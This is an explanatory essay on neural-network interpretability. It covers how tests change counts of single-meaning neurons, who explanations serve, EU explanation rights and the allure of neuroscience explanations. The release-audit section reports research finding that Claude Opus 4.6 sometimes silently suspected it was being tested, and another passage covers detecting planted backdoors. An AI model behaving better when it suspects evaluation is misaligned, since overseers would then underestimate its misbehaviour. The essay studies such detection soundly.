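A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that some of them are only inconclusive evidence that a unit has a single meaning, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. A coherent set of inputs is presumably one of the inconclusive kinds of evidence. A short description presumably just makes the unit easier to understand, since a network could use one precise quantity that takes a paragraph to describe.

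On this account, a unit has a single meaning if and only if it corresponds to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. If this is right, the pathologists who judged whether tissue features had one meaning supplied evidence but couldn't settle the question, because they saw only what made the features fire.

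The words "at the chosen level of detail" leave room for disagreement. A "golden retriever" feature may be a single unit for someone who wants to sort photographs by breed, but not for someone who wants to know how the model recognises the breed from fur, tails and muzzles.

### How the test changes the count of single-meaning neurons

In late 2026, researchers at two companies used different tests to argue that single neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed.

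In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata looks for one main job per neuron. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

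Allowing for offshoots of a neuron's original meaning can change the verdict. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata attributes this to neurons branching out into related things as they learn, and he would count this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. However, a precision test of the label "iy" would count every "do it yourself" as an error.

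*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, instead examined what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, and it doesn't cover what else makes a neuron fire, so it doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons have one main function.

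Testing a neuron's inputs and testing its output can lead to very different interpretations, as one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows. It promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has a single effect on the output. An automated description of when it fires does not mention "John". Splitting it into a "password" part and a "Gospel" part would not improve an account of which word comes next, but it might improve an account of how the model stores facts.

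An output test is likely to find fewer meanings for a neuron than an input test. The neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its contribution can change only in size and sign, however varied its inputs are.

The test used probably also explains much of the change in the figures for GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of its neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, and sampling error on the newer figure is only about 4 percentage points, but the tools and the standard changed. The 2023 simulation scoring was a harder test than identifying a main meaning.

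Better architectures may account for some of the progress elsewhere. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. The reported figure is now 99 to 100 per cent, after improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of better tools, the same judges would have to assess both versions blind.

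### Objections to the new counts

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The dispute is clearest over an InceptionV1 neuron that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a textbook example of mixed meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it.

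A shared theme alone would be weak evidence, since annotators found themes even for random directions in BERT. But "V shape" also implies what else should make the neuron fire and what should not, and the pool table and the round shapes fit those implications. These observations would be stronger evidence if Cammarata had predicted them before looking.

He revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share a V shape. Whether the neuron therefore has one meaning depends partly on how later layers use it, a kind of evidence that was also one of the seven arguments about the curve detectors.

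Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) run some of the missing tests in the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They use detection and simulation tests and compare neurons with random directions. They conclude that neurons are units of computation that people can describe concisely and predict. They also sort the computations behind a neuron's firing into modes. For example, a "Colorado" neuron has a rare "Tornado" mode, and a safety monitor may depend on that mode even though it isn't the neuron's main function.

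Even a small unexplained share can amount to many poles. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4 per cent would be 40,000 to 80,000. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires with another neuron, and no single neuron's label would reveal this.

### True labels and useful labels

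These disputes are partly about what a label is for. Mechanistic Validity distinguishes realism, which holds that "deception" is the right label only if the model really represents deception, from operationalism, which requires only that the label help people predict or control the model. It argues that labels usually imply the realist claim, while the evidence supports only the operationalist one.

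The best argument for requiring an explanation to be true is that one that is useful on today's inputs may not stay useful. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a practical task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail later. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. In the translation example, "doctor" and "male" are equally useful explanations until the first female doctor appears, and anyone who had checked only usefulness would have had no reason to expect a problem.

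People who judge labels by their usefulness can answer that the female doctor is another test of prediction. Nobody has an authoritative list of what a large language model represents, so the only evidence that a label is true is that predictions and interventions based on it worked. If a label has passed every test that matters for a purpose, it is unclear what more its truth would add. Requiring truth could also mean rejecting useful labels because no human word matches the model's concept.

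Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. What researchers can learn about a model likewise depends on what they can do to it, and their evidence may rule out some explanations but leave more than one. Joshi and colleagues still want researchers to state which explanations remain, because that indicates where a useful label could fail.

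The two standards lead to opposite verdicts on the disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 Small described earlier. The direction is useful for shifting the model's choice of name, but the label "order of names" is probably false as a description of what the model normally uses it for. Conversely, a "Korean text" label may be true but useless to anyone who can already see the text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test neurons by their usefulness. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results justify using the neurons for such tasks but don't show that any one of them represents harm, since a neuron that responds to something else common in harmful text could do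 equally well.

The precision a label needs also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues propose that a yes-or-no classifier can work even if an analysis has blended the model's underlying concepts, provided that a straight boundary still separates the two classes. Steering requires the analysis to separate the relevant group of concepts from other groups, though it may blend concepts within that group. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires it to isolate each component. An engineer who only wants a model to refuse more often could therefore use any of the eleven refusal directions, but one who wants to change a single fact has to find the component that holds it.

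## Why one explanation does not satisfy every audience

How precise a label must be depends on the task. Researchers should decide what else to tell people about a feature based on what those people want to know, and two people can use the same words to ask different questions.

### Explanations as answers

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an explanation is an answer to a question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a why-question in this theory has three parts:

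- the topic P, which is the fact that needs explaining
- the contrast class X, which is the set of alternatives that could have been the case instead
- the relevance relation R, which fixes what kind of information counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose

An answer to a why-question explains why one thing is true rather than the alternatives, and it must give the kind of reason the person asking wants. For example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why it is warped when the one next to it is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. Someone designing a power station may want to know what purpose the shape serves.

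The question "Why did the model refuse?" can mean different things. A user may want to know why the model refused instead of answering, and the reason could be that a word in the request activated a feature for weapons. A developer may want to know why this version refused when the previous one answered, and the reason could be a change in the training data. Both explanations can be true of the same refusal, but neither would answer the other person's question.

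Van Fraassen also gives rules for judging answers. P and A must be true, the alternatives in X must be false, and A must make P more probable relative to those alternatives. A must also do better than other answers to the same question.

### What people expect to hear

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. People giving an explanation adjust it to what they think the listener already knows.

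Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies small animals by features such as these:

| | Legs | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | Yes | 2 |

If someone asks why the program labelled an image "spider" and not "beetle", it can point to the eight legs. If they ask why it labelled another image "fly" and not "beetle", the number of legs doesn't explain the choice, because flies and beetles both have six. Of the features in the table, only the number of eyes distinguishes the two.

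A contrastive question can therefore be easier to answer than a request for every cause. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases. So researchers who understand a small part of a network may be able to answer some questions about it completely, but they have to find out which alternative the person asking has in mind.

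Miller's evidence comes mostly from everyday explanations between people, so applying it to neural networks is an extrapolation. He also warns that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation will help a layperson.

### Who uses a finding, and for what

Orgad and colleagues list five audiences for interpretability research, with examples of what they might do and what they need:

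| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; improve how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
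| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in ordinary language; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, would split the first row into developers, who want a system that works, and theorists, who want to understand neural networks in general. A developer can stop once changing a feature fixes the fault, but a theorist who claims the network represents a particular concept still has to rule out other interpretations.

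The audiences also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they want to understand. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) points out that a doctor needs to know why a model reached its conclusion about one patient, while a scientist usually looks for patterns across many cases. A regulator may only need to know that a model works equally well for two groups of people, which doesn't require explaining any single decision. Audiences also have different amounts of time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contrasts someone making a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientist who can study an explanation for hours.

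To see which methods people use, Calderon and Reichart also had a language model sort through 14,676 papers and classify the 2,009 that dealt with interpreting models of text. Papers about how a model's internal parts work were about five times as common in language-processing research as in other fields. Two-thirds of healthcare papers explained individual decisions, while three-quarters of neuroscience papers described general patterns.

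Calderon and Reichart infer that people who don't develop models care less about model internals. But they also find that these people prefer methods with convenient software, and Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. The figures measure what people use, which may differ from what they would find useful if they could get it.

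### Three ways of evaluating an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What happens | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do their real task, or part of it | Researchers have a specific application in mind |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, do a simplified task | Researchers want to test a general quality, such as whether people can understand the explanation quickly |
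| Functionally grounded | No people take part, and a formal measure stands in for quality | Experiments with people have already validated this type of explanation, or the method is still immature |

An application-grounded study might measure whether doctors make fewer errors when they see an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing that explanation with ones written by people. In a human-grounded study, participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say how to change the input to get a different output.

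Most tests of feature labels are functionally grounded, because a language model acts as the judge. The intruder test is human-grounded when people are the judges. Asking clinicians to predict when a feature fires is also human-grounded, because that task is not part of their normal work.

The simpler tests are useful only if their results help predict the results of more realistic ones. Fuzzing scores tended to agree with people's ratings of labels, which is some evidence of a link between the first two levels. The link to practical use is weaker. SAE labels did not help the AI agents in the CHIVE study, and a study with human users would still be needed to show whether labels help people do their jobs.

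### One feature and three readers

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which the map highlights the hospital's name on a cancer scan. They call the explanation accurate but the model faulty.

Suppose something similar happens in a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. (The details and numbers are invented.) A hospital examines its sickest patients with a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Many of the marked images in the training data showed pneumonia, and the network has a feature that fires on the mark. Researchers test the network on marked images from 1,000 other patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia:

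| | Patients with pneumonia flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark visible | 92 | 216 | 30% |
| Mark covered | 85 | 81 | 51% |
| Mark visible, feature ablated | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Mark visible, random edit of equal size | 92 | 214 | 30% |

**The researcher** wants to know whether the feature represents the mark or something that often accompanies it, such as the tubes attached to very ill patients. An adequate summary would be: "This feature fires on the portable scanner's mark. Covering the mark prevents 135 false alarms, and ablating the feature prevents 117, so the feature probably accounts for most, but not all, of the mark's effect." The researcher should also see the table, the feature's precision and sensitivity, and tests on two more sets of images, one of X-rays from other scanners with the mark pasted on and one of patients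 with tubes but no mark. A claim that the feature belongs to the network would also need evidence that it reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds.

The **engineer** wants to know why the program raises so many false alarms on images from this scanner and not on others. The mark causes them, and the obvious fix is to cover it before the image reaches the network. The engineer should be told that this would prevent 135 false alarms but miss seven more patients with pneumonia. A list of the marked training images would also help, for retraining the network, as would a test to run when the hospital buys another scanner. The feature was useful for drawing attention to the mark, but the engineer doesn't need it for any of this work. Ablating the feature would catch one more patient than covering the mark, but it would also raise 18 more false alarms.

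A radiologist may have only a minute to decide whether to trust an alarm about one patient. A suitable explanation could be: "On images from the portable scanner, this program treats the scanner's mark as a sign of pneumonia. Only about three in ten of its alarms on these images are correct. It would not have flagged this image without the mark." The best evidence to show the radiologist is the same X-ray with the mark visible and with it covered, next to the program's result for each. The three-in-ten figure alone would be less helpful because it would not explain the cause of the false alarms, and saying that feature 2,107 was active would not help either.

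If the researcher gave all three people the full technical report, the radiologist would probably not find the relevant sentence in time. But the researcher could not learn from the radiologist's version whether another feature also produces the effect.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can suit its reader without improving the reader's decisions. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably make people better at a task. They therefore recommend measuring people's decisions, speed and reliance on the model, as well as the quality of the explanation.

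They also describe a more encouraging result from 2024. Casper and colleagues held a competition to see whether interpretability tools could help people find backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. The tools generated images that showed what an image classifier responds to. With them, people detected 49 per cent of the backdoors, significantly more than with methods that analyse existing images.

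Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people's understanding instead of their accuracy. They explained to 30 people how an Austrian system used attributes such as age, gender and education to sort job-seekers into high, medium and low groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The participants included users of such systems and people affected by them. Each received the same information in one of three formats (text, a conversation or an interactive display), then completed two tasks and an interview.

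Participants could discuss whether the system was fair, but the detail and quality of their reasoning varied with how well they understood it. Conversation engaged them more and helped the researchers see what they had understood. Every participant received an explanation, so the study cannot show how much they would have understood without one. The explanation also covered the whole decision process, including the employee who checks the prediction, and people may find that process easier to follow than a feature inside a network.

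Experts can misjudge explanations too. Preece and colleagues recall that in the 1970s and 1980s, developers built rule-based medical and engineering programs that could print each step of their reasoning. The steps often made little sense to specialists, who did not reason that way. An explanation that does match a specialist's reasoning may convince them only because it confirms what they already believed, as when a program highlights the patch of lung a radiologist expected. Preece and colleagues therefore recommend also showing what happens in counterfactual cases. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, similarly warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's own view, even though the model reached its answer in another way.

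Researchers who study such trust also need a sound way to measure it. On a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica criticises the common practice of counting reliance as appropriate when people agree with an AI that is right and disagree with one that is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor alone is right in 60, and the doctor can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong. The doctor should always follow the AI, but a study using this measure would record 20 cases of over-reliance. If an explanation led the doctor to ignore the AI in a random half of cases, the recorded over-reliance would fall, but the doctor would be right only about 70 times rather than 80.

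Some experts stop using explanations. A commenter on Jessica's post, whose thesis was about software that advises clinicians in acute care, had never met a clinician who found SHAP values (scores that divide a prediction among the inputs) useful under time pressure. The commenter said people usually abandon such tools after a month or two. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a study should last long enough to see whether people keep using the explanation.

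### Whether an audience can decide what is faithful

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims about how a good explanation might depend on its audience. The first is that people's interests determine what they want explained, which almost any theory of explanation can accept. The second, much stronger claim is that their interests also determine whether an answer explains the fact, even after they have fully specified the question. Van Fraassen seems to make the stronger claim.

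He supports it with a story about a tower. Normally, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. But in the story, somebody chose the tower's height to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, among others, reply that the builder's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. The two explanations answer different questions, and the audience does not affect whether either is correct.

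Kitcher and Salmon also object that van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation. Someone who believes in "astral influence" could then explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out this relation, but then science sets the standard rather than the audience.

In the X-ray example, suppose someone tells the radiologist that the program flagged a patient because of a cloudy area in the left lung. This explanation is short, medically relevant and easy to understand. But if covering the cloudy area leaves the verdict unchanged and covering the mark reverses it, the explanation is false for the radiologist, the engineer and the researcher. Whether an explanation suits someone depends on the answer, the question and the reader. Its faithfulness depends on the network instead of the reader, so readers can affect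 it only by asking a different question.

If the cloudy area is a sign of pneumonia, the radiologist's explanation gives a good reason to think the patient has pneumonia, but it may not explain what the network did. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A medical reason is legitimate if nobody presents it as a description of the network's behavior.

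Readers can also decide how much inaccuracy to accept. The radiologist can ignore the possibility that another feature carries part of the mark's effect, but a researcher studying the mechanism cannot. Some people need no claim about the mechanism. Calderon and Reichart give the example of scientists who interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible risk factor for suicidal thoughts. That correlation is enough to propose a hypothesis that scientists will test separately. The radiologist and these scientists accept weaker or less precise claims, but those claims still have to be true.

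Jessica thinks that accepting false explanations because they improve decisions is a shaky basis for a research programme. In the X-ray example, telling radiologists about the cloudy area could make them examine the lungs more carefully and catch more cases, and an application-grounded study would count that as a success. But the benefit could disappear when the hospital replaces its scanner, and a radiologist who believed the false explanation would have no reason to expect the program's behaviour to change.

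People's preferences are not a reliable substitute for testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lien and Cheng found in 2000 that when an effect E has a single candidate cause C, people prefer to describe C at the level of detail that maximises

Δp = P(E | C) − P(E | not C)

This preference has a sound basis, since Δp measures how much more often the effect occurs when the cause is present than when it is absent. But Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people also accept empty information if it has the form of an explanation. Calderon and Reichart found that among recent papers on large language models from fields outside language processing, nearly half used model-written explanations, although researchers generally consider these unfaithful.

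Faithfulness alone does not protect the reader, because the explainer can choose which true answer to give. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan request. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, but the bank has reason to mention only the first. In a talk that Jessica summarises, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued that when explainers and readers have conflicting interests, explainers can hide important information while remaining faithful by some definition.

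## Audiences who cannot check the analysis themselves

Many people who read about interpretability findings have neither access to the model's activations nor the training to analyse them, so they depend on what others report. Like a rejected loan applicant reading a bank's explanation, they usually cannot find out what has been left out.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Before an AI company releases a model, it tests the model for dangerous behaviour and usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. Some of the evidence now comes from interpretability. Managers and officials who must judge whether a model is safe enough can read this evidence, but few of them could repeat the analysis.

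In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They concluded that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. This matters for the release because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations (1 per cent). It suspects a test in 800 of them, and all 10 cases of misbehaviour occur in the other 200. The expected rate in ordinary use is therefore 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. If the NLA detects only half of the suspicious conversations, 600 remain unflagged, and officials will calculate a rate of 10 in 600, or 1.7 per cent. They would underestimate the rate by a factor of three and could not tell this from the report.

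The researchers could check the NLA only indirectly, and they found that it flagged suspicion more often in tests than in real use. Such a comparison is more informative when it includes more ordinary conversations. Suppose the NLA flags 3 of 100 ordinary conversations (again, the numbers are invented). The true rate could then be from about 1 to 9 per cent, so a test in which the NLA flags 5 per cent of conversations would not clearly differ from ordinary use. With 30 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 2 to 4 per cent.

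Another finding from the audit had firmer support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. In one conversation, the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it.

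These clues led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Anyone with access to the training data can verify that these examples exist, even if the NLA's descriptions were inaccurate. Training a model without them would show whether they caused the problem. The claim about unspoken suspicion has no comparable record to check.

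Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, along with a website where people can try the NLAs. Outside researchers can therefore study how often the method invents things. They cannot check the finding about Opus 4.6, because they don't have the activations needed to apply the method to that model and cannot search its training data.

The claim about suspicion would be stronger if researchers also measured the NLA's sensitivity where they know the answer. For example, they could tell an open model that a conversation is a test, instruct it not to mention this, and count how often the NLA detects it. A low detection rate would be a clear warning, but a high one would not be conclusive, because being told about a test may differ from working it out. An outside auditor with access to Opus 4.6 could also choose a mix of tests and real conversations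 without telling the company's researchers which were which.

### A public record of disputes

Even an official who reads a published paper may not learn from it that other researchers dispute its conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their inconsistent methods prevented a direct comparison.

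Lan and colleagues propose a system of review to supplement the usual peer review, which normally ends when a journal or conference accepts a paper. It has three parts:

- A public platform collects criticisms, failed experiments, replications and partial results, and people can comment or revise at any time.
- Experts turn good practice from the platform into guidelines, so that later reviews take less work.
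- A tracking system records which arguments each claim depends on.

The tracking system could be the most useful part for someone who has to rely on a system card. The claim that a model suspected a test depends on the claim that NLA descriptions reveal suspicion, which depends on the comparisons between tests and ordinary use. If someone later showed that NLAs tend to mention tests whenever a conversation is about programming, the system could identify every published claim that needs rechecking. It might also catch errors in summaries, such as the course notes' description of the experiment with chess grandmasters as controlled.

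The proposal would not solve the access problem. Reviewers can argue about an analysis of Opus 4.6 on a public platform, but they can't repeat it unless Anthropic gives some of them the activations. Continuous review also suits researchers better than officials, who have deadlines. Officials would need someone to write a dated summary of the objections still open.

### What EU law lets people ask

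People affected by an automated decision sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the newer AI Act provides a right to an explanation for decisions based on AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR's wording in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the assessment, had not explained it properly. The CJEU had to decide what a proper explanation would contain.

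According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible.

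A company cannot avoid this duty just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A judge can therefore see evidence that the customer never does, and could presumably ask an expert to examine it.

Article 86 applies to different decisions and asks for different information. The main differences are:

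| | GDPR after the 2025 judgment | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that an organisation bases on a listed high-risk system, if the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content of the explanation | Which personal data the organisation used, and how | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
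| Status in late 2026 | Applies | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, but with uncertain effect |

The term "solely automated decision" is broader than it sounds. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment, an automated credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

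Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those that help run critical infrastructure. The covered systems include programs for assessing credit, selecting job applicants, admitting students and deciding on public benefits. A program that reads chest X-rays would more likely come under the Act's separate rules for medical devices, so the patient in the earlier example might have no claim under Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide the same right.

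### Whether Article 86 can be used yet

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A few days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so its starting date did not change. But the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement covers the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A rejected applicant could argue that the right already exists because Annex III names the systems. A company could reply that no system is legally high-risk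 until the classification rules apply. The text does not clearly settle which is right.

Many existing systems may stay outside the Act for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Special rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

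National courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two cases. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that one court asked whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm itself (C-806/24). In the other case, listed by EU Law Radar, the court asked whether a company has explained a result if an expert has checked it using professional skill and experience (C-245/25). Both cases were pending in May 2026, when Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

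There can be a good medical reason for a diagnosis that is not how the network reached it. Similarly, if an expert confirms that a credit score is reasonable, the applicant has evidence that the score is right but still does not know which data produced it.

### Whether a feature could count as an explanation

A hypothetical lender uses a network to score loan applications and automatically rejects any that score below 50. One applicant writes on the form that she wants a loan to repair the roof of the betting shop she owns, and she scores 44. Researchers find that her application activates a feature for gambling, and that ablating the feature raises her score to 57. Changing "betting shop" to "bookshop" on the form instead raises it to 58.

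Telling her that feature 911 was active would probably fail for the same reason as handing over the algorithm, because she could not understand or dispute it. A better explanation would be: "The program treated the words 'betting shop' as a sign that you gamble, and this lowered your score. With 'bookshop' instead, you would have scored 58 and received the loan." This names the data, describes how the program used them, and gives her grounds for a challenge.

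The lender can establish the second sentence of that explanation without interpretability, by running the program twice. The feature helps the lender find which words to change, especially in a long application. It also supports the claim that the program treated the words as a sign of gambling, but only if the feature's label is right. If the feature actually fires on all small shops with irregular income, the lender has told the applicant something false about the principles it applied.

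Under Article 86, the lender would also have to explain the program's role in the decision, including whether an employee looked at the score and could overrule it, which no feature can show. A finding about features can therefore supply only part of a legal explanation, and testing a simple change to the input will often supply the same part with less work.

### Explanations that mention the brain

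Most members of the public have no such right to demand an explanation, and they learn about findings from summaries and news reports. Research on neuroscience gives some idea of how technical language may affect them. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant facts about the brain make explanations more satisfying. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues describe that study and their own attempts to repeat it in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024).

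The participants read about psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge" (people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it), and then rated an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason, such as people's trouble taking another person's point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding, for example by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions of each also attributed the effect to circuits in the brain's frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

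Weisberg and colleagues ran the test with 81 people with no neuroscience training, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the untrained people and the students, but not among the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

Replications have given mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to repeat this finding and a related one about brain images had failed. In their own experiments, people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result suited their beliefs and criticised it when it did not. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* also lists several failures to replicate the effect of brain images. The evidence for the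 effect of words is better. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a small effect among laypeople.

Väth and colleagues' first study used one explanation of the curse of knowledge per student. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated their satisfaction from −2 to 2:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
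|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The neuroscience hardly made the bad explanation more satisfying, and it made the good one less satisfying. But the results varied considerably from year to year and came from a single example. In a second study, 430 people online rated explanations of 18 phenomena. People at every level of expertise preferred good explanations, but by a surprisingly small margin. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in 2008.

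Comparing explanations side by side does not always help readers choose the better one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes further experiments by Weisberg and colleagues in which people usually picked the better of two explanations, but not when only the worse one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without jargon. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations that give the phenomenon an empty label.

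Applying these results to artificial networks is an extrapolation, but the bad explanations have a close counterpart there. "The model refused because its refusal feature fired" sounds like it gives a cause. If researchers named the feature only because it fires when the model refuses, the sentence just restates what happened with a technical term added. A reader can test such a sentence by deleting the reference to features or neurons and seeing whether any reason is left.

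### From a paper on emotion to the headlines

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper likely to interest the public. The researchers looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion without using the word itself. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral dialogues, and called the resulting directions emotion vectors.

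The researchers then checked what the vectors respond to. They varied the dose in a prompt stating that the user had taken a certain amount of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number changed, so the vectors were not just responding to emotional words.

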